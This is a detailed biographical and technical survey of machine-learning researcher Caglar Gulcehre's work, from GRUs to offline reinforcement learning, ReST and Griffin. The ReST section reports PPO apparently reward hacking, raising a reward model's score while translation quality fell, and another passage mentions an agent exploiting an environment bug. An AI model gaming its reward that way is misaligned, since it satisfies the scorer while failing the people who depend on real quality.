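# Caglar Gulcehre: career and research from Montréal to DeepMind and EPFL

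## Early career and doctorate in Montréal, to 2018

Caglar Gulcehre is a machine-learning researcher who works mainly on language models and reinforcement learning. He is a professor at EPFL, the Swiss federal technical university in Lausanne, where he leads the Caglar Gulcehre Lab for AI Research (CLAIRE). Before that, he earned a doctorate at the Université de Montréal under Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, and worked for about six years at DeepMind, Google's London-based AI company. Most of the following dates come from Gulcehre's website.

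| Years | Institution | Role |
|---|---|---|
| 2008–2011 | Tubitak, Turkey's scientific research council | Researcher |
| 2008–2010 | METU, the Middle East Technical University in Ankara | Developer |
| 2012–2017 | Mila, Université de Montréal | Doctoral student and research assistant |
| 2014 | DeepMind | Research intern |
| 2015 | Maluuba | Part-time researcher |
| 2015–2016 | IBM Research | Research intern |
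| 2016 | Microsoft Research | Part-time researcher |
| 2017–2023 | DeepMind | Research scientist, later staff research scientist |
| from 2023 | EPFL | Professor |

Gulcehre joined DeepMind in 2017, before finishing his doctorate. He defended his thesis, *Learning and time*, in 2018 and received the degree on 13 March 2019, according to the university's record.

### Basic concepts

A neural network is a function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes in numbers that represent an image, a sound or a word, passes them through layers of simple arithmetic, and outputs other numbers, such as a probability for each possible answer. To train it, researchers give it examples, measure its error, and adjust every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error. They find that direction using the gradient, which is the slope of the error with respect to each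 weight. This procedure is called gradient descent.

A language model is a network that assigns a probability to each possible next word, given the words so far. Multiplying the probabilities of the words in a sentence gives the probability of the sentence, and repeatedly drawing the next word from the model's probabilities produces new text.

For most of Gulcehre's doctorate, the standard language model was a recurrent network, which reads a sequence step by step and carries a memory vector (a list of numbers) from each step to the next. In principle the last memory vector depends on the whole sequence, but in practice the influence of the early words tends to fade. For a network to learn that word 1 matters at word 100, an error signal has to travel back through 99 steps, each of which multiplies it by some factor. If that factor is 0.9, about 0.00003 of the signal remains at the end. Researchers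 call this the vanishing gradient, and much of Gulcehre's Montréal work deals with it directly or indirectly.

Attention lets a model draw on all earlier positions in a text, weighted by relevance, so the memory vector does not have to preserve a fact from the first line through a hundred updates.

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment and receives a reward, a number that measures how well it is doing. The agent chooses each action using a policy, here usually a neural network, and training changes the policy to increase the total reward. The agent normally learns by trying things out, but in offline reinforcement learning it has only a fixed log of past behaviour. One can also apply this framework to a language model by treating the model as the policy and each next word as an action.

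That is the starting point for reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People judge a language model's outputs, typically by picking the better of two answers. Researchers train a second network, the reward model, to predict those judgements, and then train the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. They usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the reference policy, the model as it was before this training, because the model may otherwise settle on strange text that scores well but reads badly.

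### From Turkey to Bengio's group

Gulcehre's first posts were in Turkey, at Tubitak and METU, and he held both for two years. His website lists his titles and dates there but doesn't describe the projects. In 2012 he started a doctorate in Bengio's Lisa Lab, which later became Mila. On his student page there, he listed deep learning, language understanding, reinforcement learning and cognitive science among his interests.

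He spent part of his doctorate in industry. After his 2014 internship at DeepMind, he worked at Maluuba, a language-understanding start-up that Microsoft later bought, and then at IBM and Microsoft Research. His papers reflect these stays. Ramesh Nallapati and Bowen Zhou of IBM co-authored papers with him on rare words and summarisation. A 2017 paper led by Xingdi Yuan, with Gulcehre third of eight authors, combined text generation with reinforcement learning. The researchers first trained a recurrent network by imitation to write questions about documents, then adjusted it to earn rewards, including one based on the performance of a question-answering system. RLHF works in much the same way, but with a reward model in place of the automatic scores.

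### The encoder–decoder and the gated recurrent unit

His best-known early work came in 2014. Cho, van Merriënboer and colleagues (2014), in *Learning Phrase Representations using RNN Encoder–Decoder for Statistical Machine Translation*, set out to build a network that turns a sequence of one length into a sequence of another, as translation requires. Kyunghyun Cho led the paper, Gulcehre was third of seven authors, and Bengio came last. (In this field the first author has usually done most of the work and the last is usually the supervisor.)

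The design has two recurrent networks. The encoder reads the source phrase word by word, and its final memory vector, 1,000 numbers long, summarises the phrase. The decoder writes the target phrase one word at a time. At each step it uses the summary, its own memory and the word it has just written. The researchers trained both networks together to maximise the probability of the correct target phrase.

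Translation systems of the time worked from a large table of phrase pairs, each with several scores, and searched for the combination with the best weighted total. Cho and colleagues trained their network for about three days on English–French phrase pairs, with a vocabulary of the 15,000 most frequent words in each language. They then added its probability for each pair to the table as one more score, so the network did not yet translate by itself. They ignored how often each pair occurred in training because the table already held that information, and they wanted the network to use its capacity to learn what makes a translation plausible.

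On the test set, the baseline system scored 33.30 on BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation (higher is better). Adding the encoder–decoder's score raised this to 33.87. Adding a separate neural language model of French as well raised it to 34.64, so the two networks seem to contribute different information. The gain from the encoder–decoder alone was modest, at about half a point. The recurrent unit inside the encoder–decoder proved more lasting. The team designed it because an ordinary recurrent unit had given them no meaningful result.

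That unit is the gated recurrent unit, or GRU: a recurrent network whose learned gates decide how much old memory to keep and how much to overwrite. Write $x_t$ for the input at step $t$ and $h_{t-1}$ for the old memory. The unit computes

$$z_t = \sigma(W_z x_t + U_z h_{t-1})$$

$$r_t = \sigma(W_r x_t + U_r h_{t-1})$$

$$\tilde{h}_t = \tanh\big(W x_t + U (r_t \odot h_{t-1})\big)$$

$$h_t = (1 - z_t) \odot h_{t-1} + z_t \odot \tilde{h}_t$$

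$W$ and $U$ are weight matrices, $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, tanh maps it to one between −1 and 1, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The reset gate $r_t$ controls how much of the old memory goes into the candidate $\tilde{h}_t$, the proposed new content. The update gate $z_t$ then mixes the candidate with the old memory.

If one entry of the memory has an old value of 0.8, a candidate of −0.4 and an update gate of 0.25, its new value is 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × (−0.4) = 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. With the gate at 0.01 for a hundred steps, about 37 per cent of the original value would remain (0.99 to the power 100). With the gate at 0.25, less than 6 per cent would remain after ten steps. Each entry has its own gates, so some can track the last few words while others keep information from much earlier. The original paper can confuse readers because Cho and colleagues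 multiply the old memory by $z$ and the candidate by $1 - z$. The form above comes from a follow-up later that year, and the two are equivalent if the gate's meaning is swapped.

The follow-up, *Empirical Evaluation of Gated Recurrent Neural Networks on Sequence Modeling* (2014), compared the new unit with the long short-term memory unit (LSTM), which Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber had published in 1997. Gulcehre was second author, after Junyoung Chung and before Cho and Bengio. An LSTM keeps a separate memory cell and has independent gates for forgetting old content and adding new, whereas in a GRU the weights on old and new content always sum to one. Both units update their memory by addition, which gives the error signal a shortcut back through time, while a plain tanh unit replaces its memory at each step.

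The researchers trained networks to predict the next step of a sequence on four collections of polyphonic music and two sets of raw speech recordings from the games company Ubisoft. For a fair comparison, they gave all three kinds of network about the same number of weights, roughly 20,000 for music and 169,000 for speech. The table shows the average negative log-probability on test data, where lower is better.

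| Test data | tanh | GRU | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nottingham (music) | 3.13 | 3.23 | 3.20 |
| JSB Chorales (music) | 9.10 | 8.54 | 8.67 |
| MuseData (music) | 6.23 | 5.99 | 6.23 |
| Piano-midi (music) | 9.03 | 8.82 | 9.03 |
| Ubisoft A (speech, length 500) | 6.44 | 3.59 | 2.70 |
| Ubisoft B (speech, length 8,000) | 7.62 | 0.88 | 1.26 |

Gating made little difference on the music datasets, and the plain unit did best on one of them, Nottingham. On speech, the gated units did much better than the plain unit. Each gated unit did best on one of the two speech datasets, and Chung and colleagues did not conclude which was better overall. They called the experiments preliminary, which seems right given how small the networks were.

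### Saddle points

Besides gates, which change a network to make it easier to train, Gulcehre worked on the training procedure. A network's error can be pictured as a landscape whose coordinates are the weights, with gradient descent as a walk downhill. In *Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization*, Dauphin, Pascanu, Gulcehre and colleagues (2014) argue that with many weights, the usual obstacle is a saddle point, where the ground is level but rises in some directions and falls in others. The traditional worry had been that gradient descent would get stuck in a local minimum, a hollow well above the lowest point in the landscape.

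The argument starts from the fact that a level point is a local minimum only if the ground curves up along every independent direction. (These curvatures are the eigenvalues of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives.) If each direction were equally likely to curve up or down, independently of the others, a level point with two directions would be a minimum one time in four, and one with a hundred directions about once in 10³⁰ times. Real curvatures are not independent, but Alan Bray and David Dean had derived a related result for random functions in 2007, showing that the higher the error at a level point, the larger the share of directions that lead down. Minima with high error are therefore extremely rare, and most minima have an error close to the lowest possible.

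To test whether a theorem about random functions also holds for neural networks, Dauphin and colleagues trained small networks on shrunken versions of two standard image collections, MNIST and CIFAR-10, and searched for points where the slope of the error was zero. As the theory predicts, points with higher error had a larger share of directions in which the error curved downward, but the curvatures did not follow the exact distribution the theory gives.

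Saddles trouble the common training methods in different ways, and the surface 5x² − y² is a convenient test case. It has a saddle at (0, 0), and the way down leads along y. Start at (1, 0.1):

- Gradient descent with a step size of 0.05 moves to (0.5, 0.11). The direction is right, but progress along the shallow y-axis is slow.
- Newton's method divides the slope in each direction by the curvature. The curvature along y is negative, which flips the sign of that part of the step, and the method lands exactly on the saddle.
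- The saddle-free Newton method divides by the absolute value of the curvature. It moves to (0, 0.2), twice as far from the saddle along y as before.

The paper proposes this last method. Others had already suggested taking absolute values, but Dauphin and colleagues derived the same step by trusting a straight-line approximation of the error only as far as curvature does not make it too inaccurate. In their main test, they trained a network with seven hidden layers to compress and reconstruct handwritten digits. Ordinary gradient descent stalled at an error of 1.0, and switching to the saddle-free method reduced it to 0.57. The previous best was 0.69. A small recurrent network that modelled text letter by letter also improved after the switch.

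Escaping a stall in training is weaker evidence than the landscape measurements, because a flat region need not contain a saddle point. The researchers described the recurrent network's plateau as only "possibly around a saddle point". The method also requires a lot of computation. The Hessian of a network with a million weights has a trillion entries, so the larger experiments used an approximation in 500 directions.

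Gulcehre was third of the paper's six authors, after Yann Dauphin and Razvan Pascanu. A month earlier, *On the saddle point problem for non-convex optimization* (Pascanu, Dauphin, Ganguli and colleagues, 2014) had presented the core argument and the algorithm, with preliminary experiments. Gulcehre was not an author of that report and joined for the extended version.

His website also mentions a best paper award at a NeurIPS workshop on nonconvex optimization, the study of landscapes like these, without naming the paper or the year. The saddle-point paper may not be the winner, since it appeared at the main conference in 2014. In *CfP*, the call for papers for the 2016 workshop, Mobahi (2016) promised a Google-sponsored award for the best student paper and excluded published work unless its authors had significantly extended it. NIPS (2016), as NeurIPS was then called, lists no winner in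 its programme, and it had also hosted a nonconvex workshop in 2015. *Mollifying Networks*, a paper of Gulcehre's from the same period about smoothing the error landscape early in training, would fit the subject and the 2016 date, but the winning paper remains unidentified.

### Rare words and external memory

By 2015 encoder–decoder networks could translate whole sentences, but they struggled with long sentences and rare words. *Sequence-to-sequence learning for machine translation and automatic differentiation for machine learning software*, another thesis that includes the 2014 encoder–decoder paper, identifies these as the main difficulties. Attention helped with long sentences, but rare words remained a problem because a network could only output words from a fixed list. It replaced all other words with a placeholder for "unknown", which affected names most.

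Gulcehre was the first of five authors on *Pointing the Unknown Words* (2016), with Sungjin Ahn, Nallapati, Zhou and Bengio. Their method lets the network copy words from the source text. At each step, the network computes one set of probabilities over a fixed list of words and another, using attention, over positions in the source. A learned switch divides the total probability between the two. If the switch gives copying 0.7 and attention gives an unfamiliar surname in the source 0.9, the network copies the surname with probability 0.63, even if the surname never appeared in training. An earlier method by Minh-Thang Luong and colleagues could also copy, but only from within seven positions of the current one. That limit is less of a problem in translation, where word order roughly matches, than in summarisation, where the right word may be anywhere in the source.

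Gulcehre and his co-authors found significant improvements on both tasks, and other groups adopted the method. Three years later, *Neural Text Generation from Rich Semantic Representations* (2019) used it in a system that writes English sentences from formal descriptions of their meaning. When the system produces an unknown word, it copies the source token with the highest attention value.

A pointer can retrieve a word from the input but cannot store anything. *Dynamic Neural Turing Machine with Continuous and Discrete Addressing Schemes* (2016) gave the network an external memory for storage. Gulcehre was first author, with Sarath Chandar, Cho and Bengio. They built on the neural Turing machine, a DeepMind design in which a controller network reads from and writes to a bank of memory cells. In their version, each cell has a content vector, which the controller can overwrite, and an address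 vector, which training adjusts. The controller can therefore find a cell by its location as well as its contents, and it can learn its own addressing scheme.

The team built two forms of the read and write operations. In the continuous form, the controller takes a weighted blend of all memory cells, which ordinary gradient descent can train. In the discrete form, it picks a single cell. This avoids blurring the cells together, but it requires other training techniques because an all-or-nothing choice has no slope for gradient descent to follow. The main test was bAbI, a set of artificial tasks from Facebook in which a model reads a short story about, for example, who went where or who picked up what, and then answers a question about it. The new model beat both the original neural Turing machine and an LSTM on these tasks. However, the stories are simple and use a tiny vocabulary, so success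 on them is weak evidence of how a model would handle ordinary prose. Gulcehre continued this work in *Memory Augmented Neural Networks with Wormhole Connections* (2017).

He and Chandar also taught a tutorial on such networks in 2017 at EMNLP, a leading conference on language processing. Gulcehre dates it to 2018 on a later version of his website, but its abstract is in the 2017 proceedings.

### The thesis, and what replaced these methods

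Gulcehre's thesis, *Learning and time: on using memory and curricula for language understanding*, collects five articles, including the pointer paper and the dynamic neural Turing machine. He presents them as small steps towards understanding natural language and learning dependencies between distant parts of a sequence. He also argues that the methods apply beyond the tasks on which he and his co-authors tested them, although they tested some methods on only a single task, such as translation. Christopher Manning, a Stanford specialist in language processing, was the external examiner.

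The other three articles pursue the same goals in different ways. One is about translation between languages for which translated text is scarce. The researchers trained a language model on plentiful text in one language and fused it with the translation network's decoder, which improved translation for pairs such as Turkish–English. Gulcehre says the journal version won a best research paper award at the Interspeech conference in 2022. Another article is about planning. Its decoder computes where to direct its attention for the next several words at once and learns when to revise that plan.

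The last concerns units that saturate. The tanh curve is almost flat at its extremes, so a unit stuck there passes back almost no error signal. Adding noise can move it out of the flat region. The team then reduced the noise during training, so that the network trained on an easier, smoothed problem first and the real one later. This is probably the closest of the five to the "curricula" of the title, since a curriculum in machine learning goes from easy to hard.

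Most of these methods have since given way to others. In 2017 Google researchers introduced the Transformer, which drops recurrence and relies on attention throughout. In a later abstract, on Mila's page about him, Gulcehre's group calls Transformers the cornerstone of large language models and notes that recurrent models lose detail when they compress a long text into a memory of fixed size. Attention over long texts also replaced much of what external memories were meant to do. For rare words, developers now mostly split text into fragments shorter than a word, so that a model can spell out a name it has never seen. Gulcehre and his co-authors had discussed smaller units as a rival approach in the 2016 pointer paper, but objected that they make sequences much longer and training harder. Developers still train models largely with variants of gradient descent that never compute a Hessian.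 Gulcehre later returned to recurrence, working on linear recurrent units at DeepMind and then, at EPFL, on models that combine recurrence and attention.

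## Research scientist at DeepMind, 2017 to 2023

At DeepMind, Gulcehre first worked on agents that learn to play games. By 2020 he had turned to learning from logged data, and by 2023 to language models. He says on his website that he led or co-led several projects there on sequence models, alignment, safety and offline reinforcement learning.

Gulcehre wrote many of his papers from these years with the same people. Nando de Freitas, who had taught at Oxford, co-authored most of the papers described below. Tom Le Paine twice shared first authorship with him. Ziyu Wang, Sergio Gómez Colmenarejo and Razvan Pascanu worked with him on offline reinforcement learning. Pascanu, his co-author on the saddle-point paper, also worked with him when he returned to recurrent networks.

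### Game-playing agents

Gulcehre lists an honourable mention for best paper at ICML 2019, a leading machine-learning conference, on his website but doesn't name the paper. It was *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues, 2018), which is on the list of that year's honours published by Synced (2019), an AI news site. Natasha Jaques of MIT led the work, and Gulcehre was fourth of eight authors. The conference gave two best paper awards and seven honourable mentions from 3,424 submissions, according to OxCSML (2019), an Oxford research group.

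The paper is about games in which each agent gains by being greedy but all would do better by cooperating. The researchers gave agents an extra reward for influencing one another. The reward measures how much a second agent's likely next move differs from what it would have been, on average, had the first agent acted differently. If the second agent turns left with probability 0.9, against an average of 0.5, the first agent's reward is about 0.37. If the probability stays at 0.5, the reward is zero.

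Groups with this reward collected more apples in total in both test games. In one run, an agent learned to move only when it was pursuing an apple, so a neighbour could infer from its movements that there were apples outside the neighbour's view. Jaques and colleagues caution that an agent could also influence others in uncooperative ways, so the method may not work in every game.

A year later, *Making Efficient Use of Demonstrations to Solve Hard Exploration Problems* (Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues, 2019) dealt with tasks in which rewards are so rare that an agent exploring at random never finds one. In one of the eight tasks, the agent has to find a stick, knock a ball off a pedestal, carry the ball to a sensor that opens a door, and walk through to collect an apple. Shapes, colours and positions change in every episode, so the agent can't succeed by replaying a person's moves.

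Their agent, R2D3, has a memory network and stores human demonstrations separately from its own attempts. Each training example comes from the demonstrations with a fixed probability, and a very small but nonzero probability worked best. R2D3 solved several tasks in which leading methods had not succeeded once in tens of billions of steps, and it did far better than pure imitation of the same demonstrations. In one task it exploited a bug in the environment that none of the demonstrators had used.

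### Learning from logged data

R2D3 still needed an enormous amount of practice. That is feasible in simulation but not on a power plant or with patients, where mistakes are costly and dangerous. Offline reinforcement learning can instead use the logs that such systems produce.

The main obstacle is in how agents estimate value. Many methods train a network $Q(s, a)$ to predict the total future reward after action $a$ in situation $s$, counting later rewards slightly less. Standard Q-learning moves each estimate towards

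$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$$

where $r$ is the immediate reward, $s'$ the next situation and $\gamma$ the discount, for example 0.99. The maximum covers all possible next actions, including those that never occur in the log.

Suppose turning left at a junction is worth 5 and turning right is worth 2, but every logged agent turned left. The network has no data on turning right and wrongly estimates its value at 9. With no immediate reward, the step leading to the junction gets a value of 0.99 × 9 = 8.91 instead of 0.99 × 5 = 4.95, and the error spreads to the steps before it. Because a network generalises between similar situations, raising those values can also raise the estimate for turning right, and the estimates can grow without limit. An online agent would try turning right, receive 2 and correct its estimate, but an offline agent can't try it.

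By 2020 researchers had proposed several remedies, but they had tested them on different data and with different methods. *RL Unplugged* (Gulcehre, Wang and colleagues, 2020) offered a common benchmark with evaluation rules, baseline results, and fixed datasets from Atari games and simulated motor control. The tasks differ in whether the agent can observe the full state of its environment, whether its actions are discrete or continuous, and whether the environment involves chance.

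Every learning method has settings to tune, and tuning them by playing the game reintroduces online trial and error. The rules of RL Unplugged therefore allow such tuning only on some tasks, including nine Atari games. On the rest, including the other 37 Atari games, researchers must choose their settings without access to the environment.

The benchmark's realism drew criticism. According to the NeurIPS meta-review of *RL Unplugged* (2020), one reviewer thought the benchmark wasn't ready because it lacked tasks close to industrial applications, though the paper was accepted. *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) objects that all the data came from agents trained online. The objection is fair because offline reinforcement learning is meant for cases where nobody can train an agent online.

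*AlphaStar Unplugged* (2023), a later benchmark, draws on more than a million matches of the strategy game StarCraft II played by people, mostly amateurs. The best offline methods won over 90 per cent of matches against an earlier agent that had learned by imitating people, but they fell short of online training. Gulcehre was fourth author of the 2021 workshop version.

In *Regularized Behavior Value Estimation*, Gulcehre, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues (2021) address over-estimation by replacing the maximum in the formula above with the value of the action that the log records. In the junction example, the target becomes 0.99 × 5 = 4.95, and the guess of 9 is not used. The network learns how good the logged behaviour was. The agent improves on that behaviour only once, at deployment, by choosing the action with the highest value in each situation.

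That final choice could still favour turning right, at 9. The researchers therefore added a penalty during training for any action $a_i$ whose value is not at least a small margin $\nu$ below that of the logged action $a_t$:

$$\max\big(Q(s, a_i) - Q(s, a_t) + \nu,\; 0\big)^2$$

With their margin of 0.05, turning right incurs a penalty of (9 − 5 + 0.05)², or about 16.4, so training lowers its value. An alternative valued at 4 would incur no penalty. The penalty is weighted more heavily in episodes that earned high rewards, because otherwise the network would learn to prefer common actions, whether good or bad.

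The method beat the other offline algorithms on the 37 Atari games. In tests on the nine tuning games with the full dataset, most of the improvement came from the penalty, and replacing the maximum made little difference. When these tests used only a fraction of the data, Q-learning severely overestimated values, and the new target did much better.

The researchers also tested navigation tasks in DeepMind Lab, a 3D world that the agent only partly sees. Their method did best on all four main levels. On a fifth level, simple imitation beat every offline method when the log came from an expert. When the researchers replaced a quarter of the expert's decisions with random ones, imitation did much worse and their method beat it. Offline reinforcement learning therefore seems most useful when the log contains mistakes as well as good play.

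### Reinforced Self-Training

An offline policy depends heavily on the quality of the logged data it learns from. A language model can get around this by writing new data for itself. Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues (2023) based ReST on this idea and tested it on machine translation in *Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling*. Gulcehre, Paine and Srivatsan Srinivasan contributed equally, and de Freitas was last author.

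The method starts from a model that has learned from human translations, and then alternates between two stages:

1. In the Grow stage, the model writes many translations of each source sentence. The researchers add these to the original data, and a reward model scores everything.
2. In the Improve stage, they discard every translation that scores below a threshold and fine-tune the model on the rest. They repeat this several times on the same data, raising the threshold each time.

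The improved model can then write a new dataset for another Grow stage.

As an example, take the German sentence "Der Zug hat Verspätung" and four translations with invented scores:

| Translation | Score | Kept at 0.7 | Kept at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The train is late. | 0.96 | yes | yes |
| The train has a delay. | 0.84 | yes | no |
| The train has delay. | 0.72 | yes | no |
| The platoon was slow. | 0.20 | no | no |

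The average score is 0.68. In the first Improve step the model trains on three translations that average 0.84, and in the second it trains only on the best one. Each step starts from the previous step's model and uses a lower learning rate, since a model easily overfits as the data shrink. Training is ordinary next-word prediction, and the reward is used only to filter the translations. The researchers also tried more elaborate offline losses, but next-word prediction achieved the highest reward scores.

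They used three datasets:

| Dataset | Direction | Translations per sentence | Size after Grow |
|---|---|---|---|
| IWSLT 2014 | German to English | 100 | 16 million |
| WMT 2020 | Chinese to English | 25 | 890 million |
| Web Domain (internal to Google) | English to Chinese | 1,000 | 3 million |

Every Improve step raised the average reward on all three datasets. On IWSLT, the original model scored 70.9 out of 100. One Grow stage with four Improve steps raised the score to 77.8, and a second Grow stage with three more Improve steps raised it to 83.1. On Web Domain, the second Grow stage added only 0.8 points.

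These gains show that ReST raises the score it optimises, but they are weaker evidence that the translations improved. The researchers therefore asked people to rate translations from 0 to 6. People rated all versions of ReST above the original model, but ranked the versions differently from the reward model. They rated a single Grow stage best, even though a second raised the reward further. People also rated highly a version with an explicit penalty for drifting from the original model, although plain prediction scored higher on the reward model.

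The likely cause is the reward model, which was trained mostly on good translations and scored poor ones erratically. Repeating the sentence sometimes raised a translation's score. As training moves the translation model away from its starting point, it produces more text unlike the reward model's training data. Gulcehre and colleagues suggest collecting new human judgements between Grow stages and retraining the reward model on them, but they did not test this.

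The usual alternative at the time was online RLHF with proximal policy optimization (PPO), which needs new text from the latest version of the model throughout training. The reward model has to score all of it. ReST generates and scores text once per Grow stage and reuses it in several Improve steps. Researchers can also inspect the data before training on it. Even with text being reused, the WMT experiment involved hundreds of millions of translations.

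On IWSLT, PPO reached a reward of only 71.6, using about as much data as one Grow stage of ReST. Its BLEU score fell by nearly 8 points, while ReST's did not change. This suggests that PPO was reward hacking, or exploiting flaws in the reward model. The comparison covers one PPO set-up and a very small translation model, so it is weak evidence about online RLHF in large chatbots. ReST can also overfit to the reward model, and the researchers warn that this risk rises with each Grow stage.

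Other researchers soon adapted the approach to tasks with more dependable rewards. *Beyond Human Data* (2023) applied a simplified version to mathematics and programming, where a computer can often check an answer. *Re-ReST* (2024) used self-training for language agents and added a second model that helps correct poor attempts. The method needs reliable feedback during training, and the paper warns that self-training can amplify a model's biases.

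By 2025 some of this work had moved back towards online training. *ReST-RL* (2025) still filters by reward, but it keeps only the beginnings of good solutions. The model writes new endings and learns from them online with a version of group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which favours answers that score above their group's average. On programming tests this beat both plain GRPO and a ReST variant without the online step. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, includes ReST among RLHF methods, alongside newer work on large-scale reinforcement learning such as GRPO. Later work has kept the idea of filtering a model's own output more than ReST's purely offline training. At EPFL, Gulcehre returned to learning from reward scores with Quantile Reward Policy Optimization.

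### Linear recurrent units and Griffin

In the same period Gulcehre returned to recurrent networks, which he had studied during his doctorate. Transformers had displaced them partly because a transformer can process all the words of a training text at once. But a transformer's attention compares every word with every earlier one, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the computation. In a recurrent network the computation only doubles, and the memory stays the same size.

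Orvieto, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *Resurrecting Recurrent Neural Networks for Long Sequences*, asked what it would take to make recurrent networks competitive again. Antonio Orvieto of ETH Zurich did the work at DeepMind, and Gulcehre was fifth of seven authors. Their first change was to remove the nonlinearity, such as tanh, from the memory update:

$$x_k = \tanh(A x_{k-1} + B u_k) \quad \text{becomes} \quad x_k = A x_{k-1} + B u_k$$

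Here $x_k$ is the memory, $u_k$ the input, and $A$ and $B$ are weight matrices.

This allows a computer to work on different parts of a sequence at the same time. Suppose the memory is a single number, each step halves it and adds the input, and the inputs are 4, 2, 6 and 1. Calculated in order, the memory is 4, 4, 8 and then 5. But one processor can also combine the first two inputs (0.5 × 4 + 2 = 4) while another combines the last two (0.5 × 6 + 1 = 4). The last two steps halve the first result twice, so the final memory is 0.25 × 4 + 4 = 5, as before. This shortcut fails with a tanh at every step, because the effect of the later steps then depends on the exact value that reaches them.

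A procedure called a parallel scan extends the trick to whole sequences and produces every intermediate memory. With enough processors, 1,024 steps take about ten rounds. Martin and Cundy had already used it in *Parallelizing Linear Recurrent Neural Nets Over Sequence Length* (2017) to make several recurrent designs up to nine times faster.

A purely linear network could compute very little, so Orvieto and colleagues placed nonlinear layers between the linear recurrent ones. On four tasks from Long Range Arena, a benchmark for long sequences, this network was more accurate than one with tanh in its recurrent layers. Accuracy rose from 43.9 to 50.4 per cent on one task and by 0.2 to 2.3 percentage points on the other three. On the two hardest tasks, the network still did no better than guessing.

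Three more changes solved this. The researchers made $A$ diagonal, so that each memory entry depends only on its own past and the scan requires much less computation. They also restricted the entries of $A$ so that the memory cannot grow without bound, and rescaled the inputs. The resulting Linear Recurrent Unit matched the best state-space models, a related family of linear designs, across the benchmark. Transformers do poorly on most of these tasks, but the tasks are specialised and do not measure general language ability.

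That test came with De, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Griffin*. The paper appeared in February 2024, after Gulcehre's move to EPFL, but lists him as last author under Google DeepMind, where he later worked as a consultant. It adds gates to the linear unit, so that each entry $m$ of the memory changes as follows:

$$m_t = a_t\, m_{t-1} + g_t\, x_t \sqrt{1 - a_t^2}$$

The gate $g_t$ scales the input $x_t$. A second gate controls $a_t$, which sets how much of the old value $m_{t-1}$ remains. If $a_t$ is 1, the unit adds none of the input and the memory stays unchanged. If $a_t$ is 0.9, the unit keeps 90 per cent of the memory and adds about 44 per cent of the scaled input. Because the gates depend only on the input, and not also on the old memory as in the GRU, the update stays linear in the memory.

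De and colleagues built two language models with this unit. Hawk uses only recurrence. Griffin has one layer of attention for every two recurrent layers, and the attention covers only the last 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words). They compared both models with their own Transformer and with Meta's Llama-2. The table shows each model's percentage score on MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects, and its average over six tests, including MMLU.

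| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | MMLU | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own Transformer | 6 billion | 300 billion | 38.9 | 64.2 |
| Hawk | 7 billion | 300 billion | 35.0 | 63.8 |
| Griffin | 7 billion | 300 billion | 39.3 | 65.8 |
| Llama-2 | 7 billion | 2 trillion | 45.3 | 65.3 |
| Griffin | 14 billion | 300 billion | 49.5 | 69.5 |
| Llama-2 | 13 billion | 2 trillion | 54.8 | 69.3 |

Griffin matched Llama-2 on average with less than a sixth of the training text, but it was 5 to 6 points behind on MMLU. The two models were trained on different data, which may explain part of the result. The comparison with the team's own Transformer is fairer because the data and tuning effort were the same. For any given amount of training computation, Griffin predicted text slightly better than the Transformer, and Hawk slightly worse.

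Both models trained about as fast as Transformers and generated text faster, especially long text. But without extra training for the purpose, they were worse at copying text and retrieving specific details from it. Griffin's attention covers only a window of recent text, so the model has to store anything earlier in a fixed-size memory.

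## Professor at EPFL: the CLAIRE lab and its work on model architectures

At its meeting of 8 and 9 March 2023, the ETH Board, which oversees Switzerland's two federal technical universities, appointed Gulcehre as a tenure-track assistant professor in EPFL's School of Computer and Communication Sciences. Such a post becomes permanent if the university approves the professor's work after some years. The Board wrote in *24 new professors appointed at ETH Zurich and EPFL* (2023) that his appointment would allow the school "to close a key gap in the area of machine learning". It also cited his awards and his ties to leading groups in universities and industry.

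### The lab and its students

Gulcehre writes on his website that CLAIRE develops "efficient, trustworthy, reliable" algorithms with "system-2 level reasoning abilities". System 2 is a term from psychology for slow, deliberate thought. He also says he is "particularly fascinated" by scientific uses of machine learning and wants to build agents that can learn from weak, sparse and noisy feedback.

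As of November 2026, Gulcehre's entry in the EPFL directory lists seven doctoral students. The table gives the research subjects of six of them, inferred from their papers with him.

| Student | Subject |
|---|---|
| Xiuying Wei | Efficient model architectures |
| Justin Deschenaux | Diffusion and flow language models |
| Anja Surina | Finding algorithms with language models |
| Amin Mansouri | Finding algorithms with language models |
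| Skander Moalla | Reinforcement learning and alignment |
| Tim Davidson | Whether language models recognise their own text |

EPFL lists no subject for the seventh, Yitao Xu. An older directory entry also includes Liangze Jiang and Mikhail Terekhov. Terekhov, whom Gulcehre co-supervised, now appears as a past student. Terekhov's papers with the lab include one on interpreting image generators and one on managing investment portfolios with reinforcement learning, according to EPFL's *Publications*.

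EPFL's staff page *The CLAIRE team* did not list Davidson or Xu in December 2025, so they probably work mainly in other groups. Robert West, who leads EPFL's data science lab, co-wrote Davidson's paper on self-recognition. CLAIRE has also published with two EPFL mathematics professors, Maryna Viazovska and Emmanuel Abbe.

Gulcehre's course "Training Large Language Models" is for doctoral students. EPFL's older directory entry, *Caglar Gulcehre*, describes the course as covering datasets, pre-training (the first long phase of next-word prediction) and post-training, which includes methods such as RLHF.

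### Current affiliations

After his move to EPFL, Gulcehre was also a research consultant at Google DeepMind, his former employer, according to a version of his website with a 2024 copyright notice. An earlier version, from April 2024, did not mention the role. It is unclear when the consultancy began or whether it continues. By June 2026 he was also a scholar in the reinforcement learning and control programme of ELLIS, a European network of AI researchers, according to ELLIS's *Caglar Gulcehre*.

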